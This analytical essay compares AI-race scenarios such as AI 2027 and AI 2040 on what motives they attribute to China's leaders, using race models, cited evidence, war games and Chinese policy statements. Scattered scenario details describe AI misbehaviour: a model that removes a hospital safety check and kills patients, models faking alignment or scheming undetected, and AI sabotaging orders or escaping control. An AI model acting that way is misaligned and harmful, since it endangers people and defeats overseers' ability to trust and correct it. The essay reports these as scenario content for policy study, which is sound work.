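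The American companies in the AI Futures Project's story differ far more from one another than from DeepCent. OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for safety and doesn't slow down despite rumours that its model is only pretending to be aligned. NeuroMorph raises its safety share from 4% to 9% after its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Elaris uses 7%, values its reputation for reliability and ends up with the aligned model. The story gives no safety figure for DeepCent.

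The author expects that with more companies at the frontier, at least one is more likely to succeed at alignment. By that reasoning, China does badly in the story partly because it has only one leading company, whereas Remler counts seven in real life. The author could just as easily have written a version in which Moonshot played the part of Elaris.

### A company, its regulators and Xi

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a plan to delay superintelligence by a decade. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but its portrayal of Chinese leaders is closer to a forecast than its portrayal of American ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals "have to behave in believable ways".

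In Alexander's account, Beijing agrees to joint regulation of AI because it thinks things are moving too fast, fears disruption to society and can't rule out an existential catastrophe. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, but in datacenters that both countries can monitor and under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. The unofficial *Executive summary* notes that all frontier companies would also have to publish their algorithms. Anthropic wants to keep American technology away from these Chinese companies.

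One episode distinguishes the company from the state more clearly than anything in *AI 2027*. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model go on acquiring skills after its release and could be hugely valuable commercially. But the safety case for each model rests on tests done before release, which would be much less informative if the model kept changing. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The President telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

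The Chinese regulators in this episode are less worried than the American ones, and Xi is willing to give up a valuable technology only if his rival does the same. The passage, which the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length, leaves unclear whether Xi has come to believe in the danger or is just making a trade. It is also weak evidence about which country is more careful, because the plan has America make only good decisions, while China is meant to behave realistically. Almost any country would look careless in that comparison.

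The plan's designers suppose that China hides 1.5% of its chips and secretly trains a dangerous military AI on them. Alexander presents this as the worst case the agreement has to survive, and America might cheat in the same way. The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could still gain by signing and cheating, because the agreement would slow America down. That would be true mainly if China were behind, since the agreement would also slow China's declared projects.

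*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing would think it needed the agreement. It puts the American lead at about eight months, notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and considers it unlikely that such a confident country would decide within a few years that only a very invasive treaty could save it. Kokotajlo conceded in reply that the case that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that America would then have more reason to want one. Another critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that both countries could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites.

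Even a Chinese leader who took misalignment seriously might refuse to sign the agreement. Under the plan, China builds its new datacenters in Canada and America in Mongolia, so that each country could quickly move against the other's datacenters. If the agreement collapsed, the owners would destroy their chips to keep them out of enemy hands. The same critique argues that the plan asks leaders to accept a definite danger, that a rival could wreck their economy at will, in exchange for protection from a vague one. Beijing might also worry that an unstable American president would set off the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI. To Washington, a refusal on those grounds would look much like indifference to catastrophe.

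## Which motives do the scenarios attribute to Beijing, and where do they conflict?

A Chinese leader might refuse an agreement out of ambition or distrust, or because he believed engineers who told him their model was safe. The scenarios attribute each of these motives to Beijing at some point, and often combine several without distinguishing them. The differences matter because an offer that addresses one motive may not address another.

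### Six motives

Ambition for dominance is the wish to be stronger than everyone else, so a leader with this motive would want the best AI even if no rival were close. Fear of falling behind is the wish not to be weaker. Both motives make a trailing country hurry, so they are easy to confuse until somebody offers a secure tie, which would satisfy a leader who fears falling behind but not one who wants dominance.

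Fear of American-backed regime change is a fear for the Party's rule more than for the country. A leader might tolerate a weaker China if he were sure of continuing to rule it, and might dread even a small American lead if he expected Washington to use it against him. Fear of AI itself is the fear that a system will escape human control, whoever built it. Neither a Chinese victory nor an American promise to leave the Party alone would relieve that fear.

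Distrust of American warnings and wishful thinking are ways of handling evidence rather than motives. A leader who discounts a warning because Americans gave it might accept the same warning from a Chinese laboratory. A wishful leader would find a reason to doubt the Chinese laboratory too, because he doesn't want to face the consequences of believing the warning.

The table compares five texts. A dash means that the motive has little or no role.

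| Motive | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *2028* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition for dominance | Suspected | Slight | Secondary to security | Main motive | Only in the worst case, a secret military AI |
| Fear of falling behind | Main reason to race | Strong throughout | Strong, and a reason for sabotage | Company executives only | A reason to sign |
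| Fear of regime change | Implied by the offer of non-interference | Explicit | Part of a general fear for survival | – | – |
| Fear of AI itself | Granted for the sake of argument | Strong in one scene, weaker later | Strong about a rival's AI | Some researchers | A reason to sign |
| Distrust of American warnings | – | Explicit | – | – | Regulators disagree with American ones |
| Wishful thinking | – | Explicit | – | – | – |

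Anthropic relies most on ambition. Its paper describes the Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and says that Chinese military strategists hope to use AI to match and eventually surpass the American armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states compete because nobody else will protect them, "not from a desire for dominance". They aren't fully consistent, since they also call an intelligence explosion a lure for states that want to overtake their rivals. Both statements could be true if only one country can have a monopoly on power and each state thinks it is safest holding that monopoly itself. But then fear and ambition lead to the same behaviour, and outsiders could tell them apart only by offering Beijing a way to be secure without winning the race.

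The scenarios give regime change less attention than it deserves. Hendrycks and his co-authors write about the survival of states, which blurs the difference between China losing influence and the Party losing power. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, so he presumably thinks Beijing fears interference, but he doesn't develop the point. Only Kokotajlo and colleagues make fear of regime change an explicit reason for a Chinese decision. If that fear is the main motive, Beijing might prefer a guarantee for the Party that it could believe to a larger share of the world's chips.

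AI 2027 also has the longest list of motives, partly because every change of course in a story needs a reason. It is the only one of these works in which Chinese leaders deceive themselves. In the essays and strategy papers, the leaders may gamble, but they know they are gambling, which makes them more predictable than any real government is likely to be.

### Does understanding AGI lead to a race or a bargain?

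Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders who understand AGI to race, even if they also understand the danger. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the General Secretary joins the race when he learns that AGI matters, but asks for a pause more than a year later, when he learns that it may be misaligned. In both accounts, leaders race once they recognize how powerful AI is, but the accounts differ on how leaders respond to learning that it is dangerous.

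Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage first and bargaining afterwards. Once each government knows that its rivals can disable its datacenters, it has a reason to let inspectors in, because rivals are less likely to attack a datacenter they can see is harmless. They also write that, without coordination, a state's decision to start an intelligence explosion will depend on how likely it thinks loss of control is. In Aschenbrenner's argument, that estimate hardly affects the decision, because leaders race whether they are slightly or very worried.

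All three accounts assume that a country that falls behind may never recover. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes an open-ended contest for advantage. In such a contest, a Chinese leader who fell behind could hope to catch up later and would have less reason to gamble now. But Anthropic also urges Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months while it still can, from which a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the contest does have a finish line.

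Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the urgency altogether in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter published about two weeks after Anthropic's paper. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that economies and armies took decades to absorb them. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to deploy a new military AI capability within weeks.

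Ding concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up both its own development and its own adoption. He doubts that it will, and points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. A reader replied that Ding was too dismissive of self-improving AI. The objection has some force, because an AI company can adopt its own models much faster than an army can. But a leader who fears conquest has to care about armies, and if he shared Ding's view of how they adopt AI, he would feel little pressure to race or bargain.

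### Would Beijing accept a pause?

The texts differ on this partly because they describe different kinds of pause. Aschenbrenner imagines a freeze between nearly equal rivals, either of which could win with a few months of secret work. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, under which each government would stop when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities such as hacking. They argue that armies want those abilities, so finding them would be a reason to continue. They add that nobody can yet verify compliance, and that each side would carry on for fear that the other was doing the same.

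The same paper nonetheless predicts that governments will hold back under threat of sabotage, and it suggests a joint off-switch as one way to make the standoff more stable. In its conclusion, economic growth and better relations eventually allow a slow intelligence explosion under international supervision, with an agreed division of the benefits. The paper portrays a China that would break a promise to stop but would hold back if threatened, and that might later help run a shared project.

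In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, engineers in both countries think they could verify a slowdown, but the politicians balk. In their *AI 2040*, Beijing signs an agreement because Washington accepts matching limits and the monitoring is far more intrusive.

The scenarios disagree about whether Beijing would be content with a tie. Aschenbrenner thinks it would want to win, while in *AI 2040* it settles for equality. Better monitoring would not resolve this disagreement. Both portrayals could be right about the same leader at different times, since a tie is more attractive to him the further behind he is.

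### Does Beijing fear its own AI?

A government that worries only about American AI systems is mostly afraid of America rather than of AI itself. If it feared AI itself, it ought to worry most about the systems in its own datacenters, since it depends on them and can do something about them.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a government may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, yet still gamble on its own project under pressure. Anthropic attributes concern about safety to some Chinese researchers and policy experts, but not to the leadership.

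In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, Beijing comes to suspect its own model. The suspicion affects how DeepCent trains the model, but DeepCent keeps training it. American officials in the story also fear a foreign enemy more readily than a machine. When they plan for a rogue AI in August 2027, the intelligence agencies worry mainly that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign government. Defense officials aren't especially concerned about what it could do alone. They have in mind Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with the Aztecs' local rivals and came back to destroy the city. If Chinese officials reasoned the same way, evidence of misalignment might lead them to tighten security against the Americans and leave the model running.

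### One case for all five texts

Suppose that China is two months behind the United States and has evidence that frontier AI is misaligned. What does Beijing do?

At least if the evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to race, and thinks it might attack American datacenters if it expected to lose.

The case closely resembles the events of October 2027 in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*. Beijing asks for a pause but doesn't pause alone when the Americans refuse.

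Hendrycks and colleagues expect Beijing to act against the American project, starting with spying and then perhaps tampering with training data or causing chips to fail more often. Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so the American engineers might not realise anyone had interfered. If this failed, China could openly attack the datacenters' cooling or power supply, with missiles as a last resort. The size of the American lead matters less here than in the other texts, because a misaligned American system would threaten China even if the two countries were level.

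Anthropic would consider a two-month gap neck and neck, so it would expect less testing and regulation. Its paper gives no reason to think the evidence would change anyone's mind in Beijing. In *AI 2040*, Beijing would sign a verified agreement if Washington offered one on equal terms, but would be less eager if China had nearly caught up.

The motives these scenarios attribute to Beijing conflict less than they seem to. A single government could train its next model, call for a pause at the United Nations and hack an American datacenter in the same week, and each action would fit a different scenario. The scenarios really disagree only about how Beijing would respond to a credible offer, and in most of them it never receives one.

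### Enmity and the decision to race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that helps to explain the disagreement. Each team has a capability level and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore gain speed by accepting more risk.

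How much risk a team accepts depends on a parameter called enmity, *e*. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In one case, there are two teams, capability also ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If enmity is 1, both choose a care level of one half, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity is 0.5, both take full care and the risk is zero.

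If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities exactly, the risk rises to about 67%, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Spying could therefore make a race more dangerous even if it revealed only a rival's progress.

Ding cites this model in ChinAI to question Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would be safer, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, so it doesn't really support him. When capabilities are public, the winner's level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a longer lead makes the winner more careful. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if chips could help to verify an agreement. The model is more helpful to him here, because if the measures that doubled America's lead also doubled the enmity,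 the winner would be no more careful than before.

The following calculation is an illustration that borrows the enmity scale. It isn't in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, and its numbers are invented. Let *w* be a Chinese leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and *p* the chance that racing ends in one. Racing is then worth

(1 − *p*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)).

The second bracket averages victory and defeat according to their chances, and the first reduces the result by the risk of catastrophe.

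A leader with a 40% chance of winning and an enmity of 0.7 values defeat at 0.3 and a race without a catastrophe at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. If his only alternative is to stop alone and let the Americans win, he will race as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 48%. If he is offered a mutual pause that he values at 0.5, he will race only if the risk is below about 14%. At a risk of 30%, he would race if he had no such offer and pause if he had one, so with the same beliefs and values he would look reckless to people watching his datacenters but cautious to negotiators.

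If the leader's enmity rises to 0.9, perhaps because he has come to expect regime change, defeat is worth only 0.1 to him and racing without a catastrophe 0.46. If his only alternative is to stop alone, he will race as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 78%. But he prefers a mutual pause even if racing carries no risk. Greater fear of losing therefore makes him more dangerous when no pause is on offer, but also keener to accept one. Aschenbrenner's racing leaders and the General Secretary who begs for a treaty could be the same people in different circumstances.

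The other motives also affect the calculation. Wishful thinking lowers the leader's estimate of *p*, and distrust stops American evidence from raising it. Ambition lowers the value he places on a tie. If a leader with an enmity of 0.7 valued the pause at only 0.3, he would think it no better than defeat, and the offer would not change his decision.

The calculation also shows why a trailing country's offer to pause might fail. If the Americans have the remaining 60% chance of winning and the same enmity of 0.7, racing without a catastrophe is worth 0.72 to them. They would reject the same pause and keep racing up to a risk of about 31%. At any risk between 14% and 31%, Beijing would want the pause and Washington would refuse it, even if neither government were more reckless by temperament.

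Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Taken literally, "Better dead than Red", the slogan that Hendrycks and colleagues recall, describes such an enmity. A leader who felt that way would never stop unless his rival did too. But if winning is worth 1 to him and disaster 0, and he has a 40% chance of winning, he would still prefer a pause worth 0.5 to the race. Preferring disaster to defeat therefore doesn't by itself rule out a deal.

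The possibility of cheating might make the leader more willing to race. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that America will use the pause to win in secret. With an enmity of 0.7, the value of the pause falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and he will accept a risk of up to about 31% to race, instead of 14%. With an enmity of 0.9, the value falls to 0.3 and his limit is about 35%. The more hostile leader, who was keener on the deal when he trusted it, is now more willing to race. This is the strongest point in Aschenbrenner's favour, and it also shows why verification would matter most to the governments that fear each other most. The calculation ignores the leader's own temptation to cheat, which would make his rival suspicious in turn.

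It also assumes that the American project is safe if China drops out. If the Americans would run a 20% risk of catastrophe on their own, stopping alone is worth only 0.24 to the leader with an enmity of 0.7, and his limit rises from 48% to about 59%. If their project alone were as dangerous as the race, he would never gain by stopping alone. Fear of AI would then give him a reason to seek a pause but not to stop first, unless he thought a larger lead would make the Americans more careful.

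The value of the pause is also a guess. An earlier calculation, about the General Secretary's offer, put a pause halfway between victory and defeat, which would be 0.65 for a leader with an enmity of 0.7. A pause that only postponed the race might be worth much less. Sabotage is not included, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think it is the most likely response. The leader here also treats *w* and *p* as fixed, whereas a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can improve its chance of winning by being less careful, as a real leader could by cancelling a month of tests.

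## What evidence do the authors cite for those motives?

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo et al., and Hendrycks et al. cite many sources on what China can build and what its spies have stolen. Where they discuss Chinese intentions, none cites anything a Chinese leader has said or done about the danger of losing control of AI, although China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, before any of their texts came out. The table sorts the evidence they offer, with a dash where they cite nothing of that kind.

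| Kind of evidence | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China can build | Huawei chips, electricity, Chinese language models | State funding for chips, smuggling, Nvidia's sales to China | State funding for chips |
| How the regime behaves in general | Xinjiang, Hong Kong, surveillance, Taiwan | – | – |
| Espionage | Theft from Google | Press reports on Chinese spying | – |
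| Historical analogy | Arms limits between the world wars, Cold War treaties | Nuclear deterrence | Cold War plans for preventive attack |
| Statements or acts about AI risk | – | – | – |

### Chips and spies

Aschenbrenner's chapter on China has fourteen notes, and the first nine concern whether China could build or steal what it needs. In one of them, he writes that concern about Chinese developers' dependence on American open-source models has reached the Chinese premier. This is the closest the notes come to describing a Chinese leader's attitude to AI, and it is about reliance on foreigners. The last five notes cover topics such as arms control and the temptation to strike first.

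He gives his evidence about the regime's character in the main text: the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, the censorship of text messages, and police who summon parents because a child abroad went to a protest. He also cites the Party's threats against Taiwan and its wish for a world order centred on China. These examples all concern power over people rather than how the government handles a dangerous technology.

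Kokotajlo and colleagues annotate their story heavily, but they cite fewer sources for what Chinese leaders think. The line that the CCP is "starting to feel the AGI" links to an article about OpenAI's chief scientist, who popularized the phrase. They give no source for the General Secretary's suspicion of software companies. The note beside it cites Reuters on a $47.5 billion state fund for semiconductors, to show that the Party felt differently about chips. They cite reports from CNAS and the press for the passages on smuggling and spying, but cite nothing for the General Secretary's fear of misalignment in November 2027 or the Party's wishful thinking two months later.

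The authors at least offer an argument for the wishful thinking, though it would apply equally to the White House. They write in a note that alignment research is so unsettled that for years it has been easy to find an expert who will call almost any method safe.

The authors cite better evidence for the American characters' motives than for the Chinese characters'. When the President chooses the strategy "We win, they lose", they note that the investor Marc Andreessen has proposed exactly that. When executives worry that a rival could use AI to become a dictator, they quote an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, raised the same worry with Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The Chinese documents they link to are DeepSeek's technical reports, which explain how the company trained its models. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, so he and his co-authors naturally know how people there talk.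 Unlike the American scenes, the Chinese ones draw on what the authors think such people would say rather than on real people's words.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite 52 works. The handful about China include the Reuters report on the chip fund, a study of drone warfare over Taiwan and the congressional commission's call for an American crash programme. The only item from a Chinese institution is a video from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai. They cite it for the opinions of Rich Sutton, a computer scientist in Canada, who thinks people should not resist being succeeded by AI. They cite a source for the American plan, but none for their statement that China "would not sit idle" in response.

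### Scenarios that cite each other

Kokotajlo and colleagues link to the BBC and to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security to support the claim that Chinese spies have penetrated American AI companies. They refer readers to a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, published a month earlier, for the scene in which Chinese leaders consider war. That paper offers a theory of how any great power would behave rather than evidence about Beijing.

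This is not improper, and the note's only claim, that the paper applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AGI "to some extent", is accurate. But a reader who sees Beijing portrayed as warlike in both texts may treat the second as confirmation of the first. The three groups disagree about policy, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner as an example of an aggressive call for American monopoly. But they have mostly the same information about Chinese motives, so their agreement on those motives adds little evidence.

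### Cold War cases

Hendrycks and colleagues rely most on history. They argue that fear of a rival's rise can drive a government to extremes, and note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They also cite William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's research on American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

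Neither attack took place. Russell had no power to order one, and Washington let China test its first bomb in October 1964. The two cases show that people in a threatened country will discuss a preventive attack, but they are poor evidence that its leaders will launch one. Beijing must be ready to launch one if its threats are to deter anyone. The paper's other precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, did damage Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

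The 1964 case is also the only one that centrally involves China, and in it China is the country with the crash programme. Its leaders carried on even though a far stronger rival had strong reasons to stop them. Washington never made the kind of explicit threat that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, so the case doesn't refute them. But it should be at least as relevant as Russell's opinions to how Beijing would respond to pressure on a prized weapons project.

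Compton's limit and the Cold War slogan don't come from China either. In their FAQ, Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably describe their work as exploring capabilities and incentives that states already have. Capabilities are fairly easy to document, but an incentive depends on what a government believes it stands to lose. They would therefore need evidence about the particular government, even though a defender of the paper could reply that its argument is about states in general.

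### What war games can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on interviews and on their tabletop exercises, a kind of war game. The AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30 iterations of the exercise. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The game begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen the weights. Most games end with superintelligence. Players always launch cyberattacks and sometimes invade Taiwan, and a few games have escalated into a third world war.

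The players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The AI Futures Project doesn't say who usually plays China. A researcher from OpenAI can tell the designers whether a company like OpenBrain would ignore its safety team, and a staffer can tell them how Congress would react to a leak. Neither can say much about how the Party's leaders would respond to bad news from an engineer, unless they know Chinese politics.

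The game's rules settle some of the most important questions in advance. China has already stolen the weights when play begins, so the games can't show that it would steal them. At most 14 players represent everyone, which leaves few for China and makes it hard to reproduce the story's quarrels between hawks, doves and safetyists.

In a variant called "Optimal China", the rules also make Beijing's leaders competent and have them consider both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. In one session, the AIs beat the humans easily. In a session of another variant, which gave the American government similar fears and competence, the humans paused AI development and won easily. Setting a government's attitude by rule is a sensible way to explore what would happen if it feared AI, while leaving open whether it does. Two games prove very little, but if anything, the results suggest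 that Chinese caution achieves little without American caution, because China has less leverage.

Other games have similar limits. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players of the game Intelligence Rising, assigns each team to the United States, China, Tencent or Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to the slides, players should "embody the character" and are there because of their background in developing or regulating AI. Separating Tencent from the Chinese state improves on treating China as one player, since a company can then hide something from its government. But the players' expertise is again in AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have published lessons from Intelligence Rising based on the experiences of its facilitators. People who have watched many games can describe what players tend to do, but their observations about China will reflect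 how those players imagine it.

More games would not solve this problem. Suppose that whoever played China had asked for a pause in 18 out of 30 games. The standard error on that 60% would be about nine percentage points, and another 90 games would halve it. But the standard error measures only how well the sample represents players of that kind. Those players could differ from China's actual leaders by any amount, and playing more games would not change that difference. The AI Futures Project reports its outcomes as "sometimes" or "in a few cases", which is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

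A war game is more useful for finding holes in a plot. If players representing China keep making a move the authors hadn't thought of, the authors need to account for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about these subjects, and that they understand the strategic landscape better as a result. That seems believable, but it is a claim about the options open to each side, not about which one Xi Jinping would choose. Former officials or scholars of Chinese politics might be better placed to judge that.

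### The experts

It is hard to tell how many such people the authors consulted, because the foreword to *AI 2027* mentions expert interviews but names no interviewees. The published biographies of the AI Futures Project team mention work in forecasting, AI safety, computer chips and charity management, but none on Chinese politics. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates, but only of the timing and speed of AI progress and the revenue of AI companies.

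Hundreds of people reviewed drafts. The AI Futures Project thanks some of them by name, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who once lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI. At least one person with relevant knowledge therefore saw the text, but we can't infer from the acknowledgement what she thought of its portrayal of the General Secretary. Hendrycks and colleagues thank Iskander Rehman, who co-wrote the RAND critique, so an acknowledgement is not an endorsement.

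The five supplements to *AI 2027* cover computing power, the arrival of superhuman coders, the speed of progress after that, security, and the goals that AI systems might develop. The authors wrote a whole paper about what Agent-4 might want but no equivalent about the Chinese leadership, although its decisions matter to both endings.

### Does repression imply carelessness?

Without direct evidence, a reader may try to infer Beijing's attitude from the nature of the regime. Aschenbrenner uses the Party's record mainly to show what it might do with superintelligence. The record is relevant to that question, because a government that already reads its citizens' messages would probably use better technology to read them.

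It is less clear that a repressive government would be careless with AI. Mass surveillance takes patience and attention to detail, and a party that monitors the parents of overseas students takes even small threats to its rule seriously. A ruler who accepts thousands of other people's deaths may still not accept a serious risk of his own, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten him too.

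A better argument for carelessness is that leaders may not be told about the danger. Aschenbrenner quotes an estimate of 40 to 80 million victims of Mao, many of whom starved. The famine happened partly because local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and Mao purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who criticised his policies in 1959. If DeepCent's engineers were similarly afraid to report that their model was lying, the leaders might approve the next training run because they were unaware of the danger, not because they were indifferent to it. In that case, protecting engineers who report problems would do more good than threatening the leaders.

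Even this argument separates China from the United States less sharply than it seems to. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own leaders ignore many urgent memos, and American officials push out employees sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two industrial disasters that better safeguards might have prevented, Chernobyl in a dictatorship and Bhopal in a democracy. A free press makes it more likely that someone will publish a warning, but a company can still ignore it.

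### Would a party that wants control fear AI?

The same facts also support the opposite inference, that a party so intent on control would fear an AI that might disobey. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that "the CCP's worst fear has materialized" when its AI systems sabotage the suppression of protests in 2030. They cite no source for that either, but few people would dispute that the Party fears disobedience.

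A misaligned AI can look perfectly obedient. Censors can see at once whether a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square is acceptable, but they can't check as directly whether it would still follow orders once it ran the army. A government with long experience of censorship might put too much trust in an AI that gives acceptable answers.

A ruler who fears disobedience also has to compare the AI with the people it would replace. Suppose he sees a 10% chance that a coup or revolt will remove him in the next ten years. An AI police force would cut that to 2% but add a 5% chance that he loses control of the AI. His total risk would fall from 10% to about 7%, so if the two outcomes are equally bad for him, he should accept the AI. In this case, his desire for control leads him to take a risk that exposes everyone else in the world to a 5% chance of catastrophe.

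Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much the same temptation in an appendix on power grabs, but they are discussing American presidents and executives. They write that a new dictator could have a loyal AI security service instead of relying on "potentially treacherous humans". A ruler who already has reason to distrust his generals would presumably be more tempted.

The Party's character is therefore used to support three different portrayals of Beijing, as careless, as frightened and as taking a calculated gamble. If a repressive government is about as likely to be careful with AI as careless, learning that it is repressive should hardly change anyone's estimate of how careful it will be. Better evidence would concern how officials handle AI, such as whether they have ever delayed a valuable system because they couldn't verify that it was safe.

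### The case for guessing

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in the foreword that "much of this is guesswork". In an appendix, they say that their project would lose much of its value if they retreated into abstractions. Readers would learn nothing from a scenario in which China "responds in some way", and nobody could criticise it. If the General Secretary instead offers a treaty in a particular month, a critic can explain why he wouldn't.

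This is a good defence of inventing details, but invented details aren't evidence, and using them makes it more important to tell readers which ones are arbitrary. The authors often do this. In one note they say they are "not at all confident" about the type of contract the Pentagon would use to pay OpenBrain, and that they chose one for concreteness. In another, they say they think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. They attach no such warning to the General Secretary's fear of misalignment, which matters more than the type of contract.

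Each added detail also makes the whole scenario less likely. The Party commits itself to AI in 2026, gathers its researchers into one project, steals Agent-2, asks for arms control and then comes to fear misalignment. If each of these five steps is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17%. This would not surprise the authors, who say they explored many other branches and aren't particularly attached to the one they published. But a vivid story can easily seem more likely than a vague one, and readers never see the branches in which the General Secretary isn't worried about misalignment.

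The defence applies less to Aschenbrenner and to Hendrycks and colleagues, because they didn't have to invent a Chinese leader and they ask governments to act on their account of how one would behave. They could have listed several possible Chinese reactions and said which of their recommendations would still make sense under each. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have listed several reactions too, just as their supplement on AI goals lists competing possibilities for what an AI might want. For now they leave that to others, and the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast.

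## How do the portrayals compare with what Chinese leaders have said and done?

Since the three central race scenarios came out, Chinese leaders have said much more about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent it, and two months later China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But China has not visibly begun the all-out national effort that Aschenbrenner expected by about 2026 or 2027 and that the General Secretary in *AI 2027* launches in 2026.

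### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They accept that China competes with America in AI, but think its top leaders want businesses to use the technology so that the economy can depend less on cheap exports. The leaders have not made AGI a national target and may not want it. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and see today's AI as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

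China's government plans mostly suggest that it is not rushing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest blueprint for China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because AI+ is a plan for spreading AI applications through industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is a better test because it also covers research. It mentions AGI, but commits China only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A government rushing to build AGI would probably have chosen a path by now.

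The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may be thinking of a versatile tool rather than a machine that replaces researchers. Transformer also cites an article in the *People's Daily* in which China's economic planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xi used the same three examples near the start of his speech in July 2026. No country came to dominate the world by getting electricity a few months before its rivals, so leaders who take the comparison seriously have little reason to run large risks to get advanced AI first.

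Some evidence does fit the picture of a China racing to build AGI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, called for attention to the development of AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that both Xi and Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's chief executive after the company released R1 in January 2025. The leadership evidently wants China to be strong in AI and is happy to honour a company whose stated purpose is AGI, but neither amounts to organising a race.

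A more serious difficulty for Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke is that China may be holding back because it has to. The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on scale. If scarcity explains China's restraint, China might stop holding back if it had more chips.

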